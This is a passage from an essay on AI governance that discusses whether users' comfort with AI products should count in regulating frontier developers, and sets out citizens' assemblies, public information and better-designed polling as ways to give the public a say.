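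Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to pose the greatest threat to platform companies, because these institutions are the least exposed to customers' anger. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited version of its app and urged people to support it in a public consultation. The telecommunications regulator objected that this turned the consultation into an opinion poll, and in 2016 it ruled against the company.

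### Whose comfort should count?

Even if using AI products made people more comfortable with AI developers, it would still be an open question how much weight a government should give that comfort.

Some would say that familiarity with AI products matters a great deal for democratic oversight. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1927 that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. AI users know what the products do well and badly, and they lose out when a government removes one, as Italian programmers briefly did. Many non-users know AI mainly from the news, and non-users are more likely than users to have no opinion on its benefits. A regulator who ignored users would be ignoring the people with the most direct evidence.

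Critics can object that this evidence covers only common and visible harms, since even thousands of harmless uses reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster. But non-users have no experience of such disasters either, so their caution is no better informed on this point. Users have also seen how a developer handles mistakes and changes its terms, which gives them some guide to how it will handle its next model. Delay also harms people who might have benefited from a new medicine, whether or not they use chatbots.

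On the opposing view, a person can consent to a risk only if they know roughly what it is and can refuse it, and normally only on their own behalf. David Hume made a related argument in 1748 against the claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to someone carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. People can't avoid the risks of frontier AI by closing an app. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and many of the people at risk live in other countries.

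Defenders of the developers can rightly reply that nobody could build a power station or drive a car if everyone at risk had to agree first. Societies usually settle such questions through laws, which bind people who voted the other way. The need for a collective decision is therefore a reason to let legislatures and regulators make it, rather than let a company treat its sales as the result of a vote.

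The view based on consent is stronger for frontier development, because an unreleased model has no ordinary users whose experience could count. For a familiar product whose mistakes fall mainly on the people who choose it, users' comfort is a good reason for a government to leave it alone. Agents are a harder case. Ines, the invented baker, knows whether her chatbot handles suppliers' emails well, but the suppliers bear some of the cost when it gets an order wrong, so a regulator should ask them as well as her.

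### Giving the public a say

A citizens' assembly is one way to include people who do not use AI. Organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the population, give them time to question experts and discuss the issue, and ask for recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended much wider access to abortion in 2017, and a year later 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But an assembly can't make officials follow its recommendations. In France, 150 citizens proposed climate policies in 2020, and the government weakened or dropped many of them, even though President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter".

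Discussion can also change opinions. When Texas electricity companies brought customers together to discuss energy in the late 1990s, the share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%. The choice of experts and questions therefore matters, and a developer should not control it. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a forum in four countries on how chatbots should behave. That subject is useful, but it doesn't include whether companies should build more capable models, and on what conditions.

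An assembly on frontier AI could also test whether familiarity affects people's judgment. Before the discussions began, organisers could randomly choose half of the members who had never used AI and give them a month's access to a good product. If the two halves started with different views but made similar recommendations, discussion would have corrected for the influence of use. If they still disagreed at the end, later assemblies would need to balance users and non-users.

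Public information reaches more people and costs less. Margalit and Raviv found that short expert comments still influenced views on government algorithms several days later, but leaflets on GM food backfired and balanced information on nanotechnology divided people. Information is likely to help most on subjects people learn least about from using AI products, such as failed safety tests, security breaches and near misses. Officials need information too. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. There is no evidence yet that a public information campaign would have a lasting effect on views about frontier development.

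The easiest remedy is to ask better poll questions. In surveys conducted in the second half of 2025, Fathom found that 50% of Americans trusted technology companies to provide effective AI governance, while Anthropic found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Opinion can hardly have changed that much in a few months, so question wording and format probably account for most of the difference.

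Questions about specific practices are harder to misread. ITIF's poll found that 49% of Americans supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their use, while 21% favoured deploying them. A single question about "AI weapons" would have hidden that distinction. Pollsters could likewise ask separately whether people approve of a product and whether they approve of its developer.

| Subject | Question | Possible answers |
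|---|---|---|
| The product | Think of the AI product you use most. How well does it do what you want? | Very well; fairly well; not very well; not at all well; not sure |
| The developer | Suppose the company that makes it has built a more powerful model. Who should decide whether the model is safe enough to release? | The company alone; an independent body, even if this delays useful improvements; not sure |

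Non-users would answer only the second question, about "a leading AI company". That question includes the prospect of delay because almost everyone supports safety when it requires no trade-off.

Pollsters should report how many users gave each combination of answers. If 80% of users said their product worked well and 60% wanted an independent body to decide, at least 40% would hold both views, and a report on satisfaction alone would make them look like supporters of the developer. Pollsters could also run a small experiment by reversing the order of the questions for a random half of users. If people were more willing to let the company decide just after praising its product, then liking the product would be influencing how they judged its developer.
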